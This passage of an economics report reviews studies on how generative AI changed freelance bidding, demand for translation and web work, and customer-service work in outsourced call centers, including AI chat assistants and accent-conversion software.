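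Fluent speakers may have benefited because the tools suit people who already know some English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of conversations with a major free chatbot, found that people used it disproportionately in English, above all in countries whose main language AI models handle poorly. Someone who knows no English can't check a translated proposal before sending it and has to trust the translation of the reply. Cao and Li's non-native speakers also include people in rich countries, such as German designers, so their results don't directly measure what lower-income countries gained.

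### When every proposal fits the job

Before AI, tailoring a proposal to a job took time, so a client could treat a tailored proposal as a sign that the freelancer was serious. On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com released the AI Bid Writer, which generates a tailored proposal from a job post with one click. Clients could not see who had used it.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied about 5.5 million proposals from January to September 2023 for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to rare terms such as "payment plugin" than to common ones such as "experience". Before the writing tool arrived, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored had about a 15 percent better chance of winning the job.

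To estimate the tool's effect, they compared freelancers whose paid membership included it with those whose membership did not, before and after the launch. Access raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the client, by 0.43 percentage points, from an average of about 7 percent. The evidence for this gain is weak because it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the gain faded after two months. Estimates for job offers were too imprecise to be useful. The weakest writers improved their tailoring about twice as much as the best, which is encouraging for freelancers with poor English.

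The larger change was in how clients read proposals. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent, and the link with job offers fell by 79 percent. Hypothetically, if tailored proposals had received callbacks 9 percent of the time and generic ones 5 percent, the gap would shrink from four points to about two. The link between callbacks and freelancers' review scores for past work on the platform rose by 5 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that clients turned to evidence that AI cannot easily fake, and that this may favor established freelancers over newcomers.

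These changes were measured across the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group for comparison, so they may partly reflect GPT-4, a more capable model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Which tool was responsible matters little to a freelancer. Clients' shift toward review scores was much smaller than their loss of interest in proposals, so they did not simply replace proposals with reviews.

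Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring, so if the AI writing tool helped some freelancers win jobs, others probably lost them. Most users sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. Freelancers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer on a draft than they usually did, possibly because they edited more carefully when the job suited them.

### Hiring without useful proposals

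Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, asked who would win jobs if clients could no longer learn anything from proposals. They used Freelancer.com data on about 61,000 small coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and had an AI model score how well each proposal addressed its job post. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer as much as bidding $26 less.

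Suppose one programmer bids $140 and discusses the client's problem, while another bids $120 with a standard letter that scores one standard deviation lower. The better proposal is worth $26 to the client, who therefore tends to prefer the first programmer despite the $20 higher bid. If both can send an excellent proposal with one click, the cheaper programmer has the advantage.

After AI tools spread, clients paid much less attention to proposals' scores. They were right to, because a good proposal no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. But other things changed in the same period, including the jobs that clients posted. To isolate the effect of proposals, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

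In the model, freelancers choose a price and how much effort to put into a proposal. Effort is easier for abler people, so they write better proposals. The researchers first estimated from the data how a freelancer's chance of winning a job depended on her price and effort. Assuming that freelancers choose what is best for them, they then worked out what ability and costs would explain each person's choices. Finally, they used clients' decisions to estimate that clients valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52.

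They then removed proposals from the model, so that freelancers competed only on price and what their profiles showed, and calculated who would get each job. Clients hired people in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and people in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average pay fell by 5 percent, and clients filled 1.5 percent fewer jobs. Able freelancers lost work because they tended to have higher costs and could not match the lowest bids. Reputation and other profile information did little to help them because it explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

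The 19 and 14 percent figures come from simulating an extreme case, and nobody has observed such a change in hiring. In the simulation, proposals carry no information, but Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself, which could make weaker programmers better.

The model estimates ability from the effort people put into proposals, which may understate the ability of non-native speakers. A good programmer who finds English difficult may write short, generic proposals and get too low an ability estimate. Some of the bottom fifth who gain work could therefore be people whom language had held back. This can't be true of everyone in the group, because better proposals did, on average, predict better work before ChatGPT.

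### Newcomers without a record

Newcomers have no reviews, so a good proposal used to be one of the few ways they could show their ability. Writing tools make good proposals easier to write, but they have also brought newcomers more competitors. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward. The share of applicants who had never won a job on the platform rose from 71 to 84 percent. The median time between opening a job post and applying fell from 42 to 26 seconds.

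Some of the new competition came from richer countries. India's share of the applicants fell from 36 to 30 percent, and Germany replaced Egypt as the fifth-largest source.

An application's chance of success fell to 45 percent of its earlier level, so a freelancer needed about 2.2 applications to have the same chance that one used to give her. Because clients filled nearly as large a share of their jobs as before, almost all of this fall came from more applications competing for each job.

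This is hardest on people who can't pay to apply more often. In 2023, a free account on Freelancer.com allowed six bids a month, while an account with 100 bids and the AI Bid Writer cost $8.95. Cui and colleagues found that before the tool launched, about 0.7 percent of bids won the job. At that rate, a freelancer who makes six bids in a month has a 4 percent chance of winning at least one job, and one who makes 100 has about a 50 percent chance. A newcomer's chances are probably lower. The fee is small for an established programmer in Bengaluru but a risk for a student in Malawi who hasn't earned anything yet.

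But clients' interest in work histories may not last. Cui and colleagues' data end five months after the AI Bid Writer appeared, while Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win per quarter, using the freelancer's self-description, education and experience, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then compared how the importance of each factor changed in jobs with high and low exposure to AI.

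In the most exposed work, such as translation, the first three together became 7.8 percent less important relative to unexposed work, while price became 1.1 percent more important. Reputation lost about as much importance as self-description, which a general distrust of AI-written text would not explain. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, so they see less reason to pay for a strong record.

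Part of the 7.8 percent is arithmetic, because the four parts have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed work. A more direct test compares freelancers with strong profiles to those with weak ones. The lead of those with strong profiles shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3 percent more in the final year. Work also moved toward freelancers with lower rates, but this was clear only in the final year, when the shift reached 7.9 percent.

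Everyone in the study had already won a contract in 2022, so the results do not show how newcomers fared. The study also takes hourly rates from a single date, March 2026, so it counts a freelancer who cut her rate during the study period as cheap for the whole period.

If the trend extends to newcomers, it should help those in lower-income countries, because clients would care less about their weaker records and more about their low prices. A programmer in Dhaka could win her first job without perfect English by bidding $60 when a German programmer asks for $140. But thousands of others in Dhaka, Lahore and Nairobi can send an equally good proposal and bid $55. A competent newcomer may therefore find her first client more easily than before but still struggle to raise her rate once she has proved herself.

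## Demand for freelance work after generative AI arrived

AI may change how many freelance jobs clients post. Since 2023, economists have used platforms' records to find out which kinds of work have gained or lost demand.

### The first year after ChatGPT

In one of the first studies, published in 2024, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in text-heavy work, such as copyediting and proofreading, with others whose work ChatGPT barely affected at first, such as video editors. They report in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their summary for Brookings, that the text workers lost about 2 percent of their monthly contracts and 5 percent of their monthly earnings within six to eight months. The losses were still growing when the data ended, and freelancers with the best records lost the most.

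Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts instead of contracts, because when some freelancers quit, the contracts of those who remain can give a distorted picture of demand. They used about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing had fallen by 30 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work, posts for software, apps and websites by 21 percent, and posts for engineering by 10 percent.

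Such broad categories can hide opposite changes. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 groups by the skills that clients asked for. It called a group substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert, and complementary if the work still required an expert but the model would at least halve the time. Twelve groups were substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 neither.

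Job posts in the substitutable groups fell by 25 percent relative to the unaffected ones, mostly because clients posted fewer jobs lasting three weeks or less. Posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59 percent. The complementary groups showed no clear change overall, but posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, and posts open to novices declined. The loss of short and novice jobs matters more for lower-income countries than its size suggests, because newcomers use these jobs to build a record.

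Much of the 25 percent gap came from growth in the unaffected groups. The number of posts in the substitutable groups fell by only 7 percent. A writer in Nairobi who kept her share of the market would therefore have lost about 7 percent of her jobs.

### Translators and web developers

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) reports a more hopeful result for programmers. The study followed freelancers on a popular platform from May 2022 to October 2023 and compared translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar records. After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less, while web developers accepted 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more.

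The 66.5 percent was calculated from the logarithm of monthly earnings and is not a rise in dollars. The web developers in the data had no new job in about four months out of five. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add $1 to every figure before taking logarithms, which makes a move from no jobs to one count as a very large increase.

Suppose eight in every 100 developers get a $600 job in a month when they would otherwise have had none. The average logarithm rises by 0.08 × ln(601), or 0.51, which converts to a gain of about 67 percent. But the group earns only $48 more per developer, or 7 percent of the $646 that web developers in the data averaged per month. The translators' 29.7 percent has the same weakness, so the changes in the number of jobs are a better guide.

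The choice of construction designers as the comparison group is a bigger problem. Qiao and colleagues later added 11 more markets, and ten of the 13 did better than construction design. Photographers had the largest gain in jobs, 24 percent, although ChatGPT could help them with little more than messages and marketing. These gains more likely reflect a bad year for construction design, for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the web developers' small gain may not be real, and it would be a loss if photographers were the comparison group. The translators' loss is more convincing because they did worse than even a weak comparison group.

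### The inflection point

To explain why the same software helped one group and hurt another, Qiao and colleagues built a model in which AI does a share *a* of the tasks in each job. This cuts the freelancer's cost from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But as AI improves, more clients do the work themselves with AI, so *S*(*a*), the most that any client would pay a freelancer, also falls. With *n* identical freelancers, each one sells

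*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

jobs, where *b* measures how quickly the price drops as freelancers offer more work. What matters is the difference between the two amounts in the first bracket. In this invented example, the cost without AI is $40:

| Share of tasks AI does | Most a client would pay | Freelancer's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 40% | $92 | $24 | **$68** |
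| 80% | $68 | $8 | $60 |
| 100% | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Up to 40 percent, which Qiao and colleagues call the inflection point, each improvement in AI saves the freelancer more than it lowers what clients will pay. Beyond that point, the reverse is true. They assume that clients switch to AI faster and faster as it improves, so an occupation that has passed the point cannot go back. On this account, ChatGPT took translation past its inflection point at once, while web development had not yet reached its own.

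They tested the idea with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the model is right, no market that lost from the first version of ChatGPT should have gained from the second, and none did. But only three of the 13 markets had lost from the first version, so only those three could have contradicted the model. The result for web development is more telling. Jobs there rose by 6 percent after the first release and by almost nothing after the second. In the model, gains shrink to zero as an occupation reaches its inflection point, so web development may already have been close to that point in 2023.

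The model also keeps the number of freelancers, *n*, fixed. In practice, AI lets more people attempt the work, and if *n* rises, each freelancer sells fewer jobs even while the occupation as a whole is gaining.

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023 on a platform where 92 percent of freelancers come from developing economies. They found that job posts in the submarkets closest to what language models can do fell by about 20 percent relative to the others, and that programming fared no better than the rest of these exposed submarkets. Bids for programming jobs fell much less than posts did, so each job attracted about 22 percent more bids. Many of the extra bidders were established freelancers from other fields, especially those with top ratings, who could now write code with ChatGPT's help.

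A report by economists at OpenAI and Upwork gives the best recent evidence on whether web development has since passed the point. In it, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compare Upwork's posts in the first half of 2026 with those of a year earlier:

| | Change in share of all Upwork posts |
|---|---|
| Web development | −1.98 points |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 points |
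| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 points |
| Quality-assurance testing | +0.58 points |
| Mobile development | +2.27 points |

Web development lost more share than any other category. But the five changes nearly cancel out, so software work as a whole kept its share while shifting from websites toward phone apps and testing. Work on ordinary websites has probably passed the inflection point, while app development apparently has not. These figures are shares, though, and a category can lose share while its number of posts grows. The categories are also too broad to be conclusive, since "web development" covers both a restaurant's home page and a bank's payment system. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, makes the same objection to earlier research and calls for measuring each task separately.

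### Translation as an export

A translator in Cairo who puts American contracts into Arabic exports a service that consists entirely of language work. Machine translation lowers language barriers for other exporters by doing the same work.

Demand for translators began to weaken before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that translators' employment grew more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because machine translation tools had already affected it. Studies with data starting in 2021 or 2022 therefore cover only the latest part of the decline.

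Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent relative to unaffected work. Qiao and colleagues found that the number of jobs per translator kept falling through 2023, with no clear difference between translators in the United States and those elsewhere. For web developers, however, jobs rose by about 16 percent in the United States and about 6 percent elsewhere, perhaps because Americans had better access to ChatGPT.

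Experienced translators lost more work than others. Those with an above-median number of past jobs lost about 14 percent of their work, and the rest lost about 4 percent. Either clients no longer saw a reason to pay for experience, or experienced translators expected demand to fall and moved to other work. In the second case, their income would have fallen less than their number of translation jobs.

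Translators of small languages may be safer for now because machine output is worse in those languages, but they also have fewer clients. The remaining work in large languages includes checking machine translations of contracts and medical texts, which takes fewer hours per page than translating from scratch.

For most countries, the direct loss of export income from translation should be modest. In Qiao and colleagues' data, web developers earned about 11 times as much in total as translators, so a 10 percent fall in web development income would cost freelancers about as much as losing all the translation work.

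### Contracts with developing countries

Few of these studies separate exports from other freelance work. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), a set of conference slides, does so using contracts from January 2022 to December 2024 on a global platform where 91 percent of transactions cross a border. Most clients are in the United States, Australia and Britain, and most freelancers are in developing countries, especially South Asia.

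Contracts on the platform specify more than 2,700 skills. For each one, Betai and Chen asked a GPT model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well generative AI could do the work compared with a person. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the answers. In their rankings, which use a scale of 10, software engineering scored 9.4, translation into British English 9.2 and web development 9.0. Soldering scored 2.9 and firefighting 2.2. Papiamento, a Caribbean creole, scored 2.4.

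They then estimated whether contracts changed more after ChatGPT's release in skills with higher scores. The change at a given level of exposure is

exp(coefficient × exposure) − 1

For the total value of contracts with developing countries, the coefficient is −0.820. Betai and Chen give the average exposure as 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65, and one slide reports a 53 percent fall in value at that level. But 53 percent is simply 0.820 × 0.65, without the conversion from logarithms. The correct figure is 1 − exp(−0.533), or 41 percent. Their summary gives 43 percent, which fits an average exposure of about 0.695, as do their other results:

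| | Coefficient | Fall at exposure 0.65 | Fall at exposure 0.695 | Fall on the slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | −0.820 | 41% | 43% | 43% or 53% |
| Number of contracts | −0.608 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Number of buyers | −0.601 | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Number of freelancers | −0.612 | 33% | 35% | 35% |

The 34 percent fall in contracts compares a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical one that AI could not do at all, and no skill on the list scores zero. It does not mean that developing countries' exports through the platform fell by a third. Comparing two real skills is safer. By the same formula, contracts for web development fell by 31 percent relative to soldering. Part of such a gap may come from growth in the less exposed work, as in the study by Teutloff and colleagues.

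The scores are also strange at the bottom of the list, which includes discontinued products such as Google Wave and the phone operating system Symbian. The programming language COBOL scores only 2.8, although language models can write it. This probably matters little, because such skills account for few contracts.

The true losses could be larger than the estimates for two reasons. Judging by the number of observations, the analysis seems to leave out weeks in which a skill had no contracts, so it would miss a market that disappeared. Average exposure is also so high that even typical "unaffected" work competes somewhat with AI. Copy typing, for example, has an exposure score of 9.0, although Demirci and colleagues put data entry in their comparison group.

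Betai and Chen found no effect on contracts with freelancers in developed countries. If this is right, AI reduced demand for certain skills specifically where lower-income countries supplied them. One possible reason is that clients sent simple tasks to cheap freelancers abroad and complicated ones to expensive freelancers nearby, and AI replaced mostly the simple tasks. In the bookkeeping example, too, low wages became less of an advantage once software did most of the work.

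Another reason is that freelancers in rich countries hold few of the platform's contracts, which makes a moderate loss hard to detect. The slides give neither the estimate nor its margin of error, so the difference between the two groups of countries is much less certain than the fall itself.

### Fewer contracts and fewer winners

At average exposure, freelancers who stayed on the platform had 37 percent fewer contracts each, but the average value of a contract rose by 41 percent. Together, these changes imply a loss in earnings of about 11 percent (0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89), which Betai and Chen could not distinguish from no change. The typical freelancer who stayed therefore earned roughly the same as before, while many others stopped getting work.

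This seems to conflict with their main results. Total value fell by more than the number of contracts, so the average contract in an exposed skill became about 13 percent smaller. The findings can both be true if established freelancers moved to larger projects while newcomers took smaller ones than newcomers used to. Betai and Chen do not say whether that happened.

Chin and colleagues also found that, through the end of 2025, fixed-price jobs involving AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than other jobs in the same line of work. These jobs also combined tasks that clients had rarely bought together, such as making a video and running the campaign that uses it. A freelancer in Lahore who only edits text would have to learn several other skills, or find partners, to bid for them.

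Earnings also became more concentrated. In Betai and Chen's data, the share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1 percent of freelancers rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. If their share of earnings rose from 30 to 48 percent, for example, everyone else's would fall from 70 to 52 percent. Everyone else would then lose about a quarter of their income if total earnings stayed the same. A country can therefore keep its export revenue while far fewer people make a living from it.

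This can be true even though Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that the best freelancers lost most. They followed people who were already successful before ChatGPT, while Betai and Chen's measure covers whoever is at the top at a given time. A market can become more concentrated even as new freelancers replace those at the top. The studies also cover different platforms and periods, so results for top freelancers may have changed after 2023.

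Freelancers in exposed skills mostly moved to related skills, which tended to be just as exposed. Few learned to work with AI as a separate skill, though those who did gained the most. In the study by Liu and colleagues, freelancers who moved toward programming avoided a loss of earnings. Those who stayed in exposed work lost about 21 percent relative to people in less exposed work, or $1,230 a year for an average earner. The dollar figure is rough because this estimate, too, uses logarithms of earnings with many zeros. Moving to programming worked well in 2023, but a freelancer who learned to build simple websites then may now have to change skills again.

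### Price, skill and low-wage sellers

The Upwork study by Siddiq and Zhang runs to March 2026, later than most of the other data. It found that freelancers' profiles had come to matter less and price more, and that this shift was still under way in the final year. By then, in the most exposed work, price had become 1.8 percent more important, while experience, reputation and self-description together had become 10.1 percent less important. The study does not show that price now matters more than skill.

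The shift toward cheaper freelancers favors sellers in low-wage countries, but it was too small to offset the fall in work. In the final year, contracts in the most exposed categories, which are all in translation, were down 9.6 percent relative to unexposed work. Combined with that year's 7.9 percent shift toward cheaper freelancers, this implies that the cheaper half of freelancers lost about 6 percent of their work and the more expensive half about 13 percent.

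The shift toward cheaper freelancers may also be partly chance. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories, a shift at least as large as the real one appeared in 12 percent of the shuffles for the final year, and in 41 percent for the whole period. Far fewer shuffles matched the real fall in the importance of experience and self-description.

The losses Siddiq and Zhang estimate look much smaller than Betai and Chen's 34 percent, partly because of their method. They add one to each freelancer's number of contracts before taking logarithms, so for someone with one contract a quarter, a 9.6 percent fall in their measure means about 19 percent fewer contracts. Their data also leave out anyone who had closed an account before March 2026.

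The exposure scores differ even more. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, full-stack web development scores 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and graphic design scores zero, while Betai and Chen rate programming and Photoshop work above 0.9. Siddiq and Zhang therefore compare translators with a group that includes many programmers and designers. If AI has also reduced demand for programmers and designers, this comparison understates the translators' loss.

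*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, calls their position an adoption bind because they work with the same AI tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. A freelancer who refuses to use AI will be slower than her rivals, and her clients can still use it.

### From platforms to exports

These studies provide fewer independent results than their number suggests. Demirci and colleagues count 2,712 skill tags on their unnamed platform, Liu and colleagues count 2,719, and Betai and Chen rank 2,742 skills. These are probably three versions of the same list, in which case all three studies describe one company's customers. Qiao and colleagues do not name their platform either, but its job categories match Upwork's. Most of what economists know about AI and freelancing therefore comes from two platforms, and a change in either platform's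 fees or marketing could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, though web traffic to their platform stayed about the same around ChatGPT's release.

Work that disappears from a platform may still be exported. A client who likes a programmer in Bengaluru may start paying her directly to avoid the platform's fee, or hire the agency she works for to take over the project. This would bias the estimates only if it became more common in exposed work than in other work after 2022. That could have happened if AI led clients to combine small tasks into larger projects, for which a lasting relationship is more useful. None of these studies tracks freelancers' work off the platform. They also leave out the contracts of large software firms, whose clients can't replace a team of 50 with a chatbot as easily as they can replace a blog writer.

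The pandemic makes ChatGPT's effect on demand harder to isolate. Demand for online work surged during the lockdowns, and ChatGPT appeared as that boom was ending and interest rates were rising. Start-ups that had used cheap funding to buy websites and blog posts had to cut back. If those cuts hit writing and web development harder than other work, a difference-in-differences comparison would not remove their effect. Such shocks make a decline in exposed occupations hard to interpret on its own, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

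Two findings suggest that the slump is not the main cause. Liu and colleagues found no effect in a placebo test that used November 2021 as the false date, although the test can't exclude a shock that came only in late 2022. The timing of the losses is better evidence. A slump after a boom should fade, but in Siddiq and Zhang's data the loss of contracts in exposed work was larger in the year to March 2026 than in the years before.

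Chin and colleagues report that job posts on Upwork fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and that posts for content writing fell at more than twice the overall rate. Even non-native speakers who gained on native speakers after ChatGPT's release were therefore competing for fewer jobs.

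## Workplace studies of AI in outsourced call centers

Freelance platforms record who wins each job, but call centers work under private contracts, so economists who study them depend on employers for data. These data can show second by second how AI changes an agent's workday, but seldom how many agents the employer would have hired without AI.

### The steps of a call

An agent who takes a call about a wrong bill has to understand the problem, look up the account, decide what to do, tell the customer and record what happened. The 13 representatives interviewed for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) described much the same routine. AI can now help with every step, and in simple cases it can do the whole job:

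| Step | AI that helps an agent | AI that works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Suggests what the problem is | Asks the customer and sorts the request |
| Looking up | Finds the customer's records and the relevant instructions | Reads out an account balance |
| Deciding | Proposes a solution | Resets a password |
| Speaking | Drafts replies or changes the agent's accent | Talks or writes to the customer |
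| Recording | Drafts a note for the agent to check | Writes and files the summary |

*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study based partly on interviews with exporters, reports that automatic summaries save Philippine call centers 30 to 60 seconds a call. Since about 2023, a center in Makati, Metro Manila, has used an "agent assist" tool that listens to calls and gathers information for the agent (Fortune, 2025). Most of the tasks that Philippine centers fully automate are simple, such as password resets, profile updates and questions about balances.

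### An assistant for chat agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI in outsourced customer service. It uses the records of 5,172 agents who gave technical support to small American businesses on behalf of a large software company. About 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and some worked for subcontractors. They used text chat rather than the telephone. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem.

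The assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. An agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly between the fall of 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session. Only two people taught these sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once. The average share of a team's agents with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. Because colleagues in the same job got the tool in different months, the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

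The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent, from an average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed, so on average agents did not work faster by doing worse work. Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could inflate the estimate if they favored their strongest people. But the estimated gain was larger when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date each agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own start date.

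Novices and less skilled agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing and did slightly worse on quality. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. Some of the improvement came from learning. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimate is rough.

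Faster training makes it cheaper to open a call center where few people have done the work before. It also reduces the advantage that Manila's experienced workforce gives it over newcomers.

The assistant also improved agents' English. An AI model rated agents' writing on two five-point scales, for how easy it was to understand and how closely it resembled a native speaker's American English. Both ratings rose, more so in the Philippines than in the United States. But the middle half of agents had already scored between about 4.3 and 4.7 on both scales. At that level, the remaining problems are phrases such as "have a blessed day", which is correct but sounds unusual to most Americans. The result therefore doesn't show that someone with poor English could do the job with the assistant's help.

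Customers became more polite. The tone of their messages improved by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent of chats. Newer agents were also less likely to quit, but the evidence for this is weaker because managers may have given the tool to agents they expected to stay.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and current models are far more capable. A better assistant might raise productivity by much more than 15 percent, but a better model can also handle customer conversations without an agent. The study is a good guide to what happens when AI advises agents, but it can't show how long employers will keep needing them.

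### A smaller gain at Alibaba

A later trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba found much smaller savings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 chat agents with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. The agents served users of Alibaba's Taobao site, so their work was not an export, but retailers elsewhere buy similar work from Manila.

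Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent. Many agents rarely used it, and using it in every chat would have shortened them by an estimated 4.1 percent. The gain was probably small because the assistant mainly helped agents understand the problem and propose a solution. Understanding the problem took only 36 seconds of a chat that lasted almost eight minutes, so access saved about three seconds on that step and five seconds overall. In the American software company's chats, understanding the problem took most of the time.

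Customers gave slightly higher ratings when agents had the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. This happened after about 38 percent of chats with or without the assistant. A company that looked only at ratings would have thought it was solving more problems. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents often had several chats open, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat.

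AI can also save time by guiding agents' training rather than taking part in their calls. At a financial services company, a tool that assessed agents' performance for this purpose cut the time they spent on each call by 10 percent, according to *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025).

Agents don't necessarily benefit from working faster. Managers at the American software company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, and said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. A Filipino agent told the news site Rest of World, in an article on Scroll, that "it's like we've become the robots." He said his AI "co-pilot" was helpful, but that he could not let a call run past five to seven minutes.

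### Changing an agent's accent

On the telephone, an agent also needs an accent that customers can understand, or are willing to listen to. Accent conversion changes how she sounds as she speaks. *PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Texas A&M University. An encoder splits her speech into pieces a fiftieth of a second long and gives each piece one of 200 sound codes. A translator replaces the codes for an Indian pronunciation with codes for an American one, and a decoder turns the result back into speech in her own voice. The process takes about a quarter of a second and leaves her words unchanged.

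To train the translator, the researchers needed recordings of Indian speakers with American accents, which do not exist. They made artificial ones by combining a computer's American pronunciation of each sentence with the Indian speaker's voice and timing. They then tested the system on four speakers it had not heard before:

| | Indian speakers | Indian speakers after conversion | American speakers |
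|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that software classed as a native accent | 13.5% | 97% | 100% |
| Strength of accent, rated by listeners out of 9 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Sound quality, rated by listeners out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Transcription errors per 100 words | 11 | 24 | 5 |

The system made the speakers sound American, but transcription software then made twice as many errors. Errors also rose, to 35 per 100 words, when the researchers ran the speech through the encoder and decoder without changing the accent, so the cause is probably the process of taking the speech apart and rebuilding it rather than the new accent. The system was also designed mainly to protect privacy by hiding where speakers come from, not to make them clearer. Human listeners may cope better than transcription software.

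Commercial products may work better, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, the Californian vendor Sanas says its software runs on the agent's laptop with a 200-millisecond delay, and that clients see shorter calls and fewer customers hanging up. A promotional report by HFS Research says more than 250,000 agents have access to Sanas and that the software enlarges the pool of eligible recruits in the Philippines and India by 20 to 37 percent. *A new voice morphing application*, a March 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that a search for a credible outside evaluation of Sanas found none.

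Babel and Cardoso (2026), two linguists at the University of British Columbia, dispute the reason for using such software in *Accentism for profit?*. They point out that the perceived strength of an accent is a poor guide to how well people understand it, and that listeners get better at understanding an accent by hearing it. They add that agents in India and the Philippines may speak their own variety of English as a first language. They call the practice discriminatory and doubt that companies would use it on someone from Newfoundland. Agents have already found that customers become abusive when an accent seems fake.

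Roch LeBlanc of the Canadian union Unifor told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that accent software changes customers' idea of whom they are talking to, Global News reported. Critics also fear that the software will move more Canadian jobs abroad. Telus Digital, which uses it in its call centers, told HR Reporter that many agents find their calls more pleasant with it. The company does not currently use the software on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada, and it promised to tell customers more clearly when AI is altering a voice.

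The two complaints have opposite implications for exporters. Software that works as advertised may demean an agent in Hyderabad but still help her get the job. A Queen's University researcher proposed letting agents choose whether to use it. This would partly address the first complaint, but agents whose bonuses depend on short calls may not feel free to refuse.

### New countries or fewer centers

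Live translation could let agents serve customers whose language they don't speak. Sanas (2026) advertises it in more than 30 languages. But live speech is harder to translate than text, and the best evidence from a real service still comes from the text chat trial in which English-speaking Filipino agents helped customers who wrote in languages such as Korean.

Bjurman Bergman and Wang think accent tools could both help and hurt the Philippines. Its call centers hire only about 15 percent of applicants, and the tools could let companies hire more of the rest, especially outside Manila. But Filipinos' familiar accent is one of the country's main selling points. If agents in a cheaper country can sound American too, the Philippines could lose work or have to accept lower pay.

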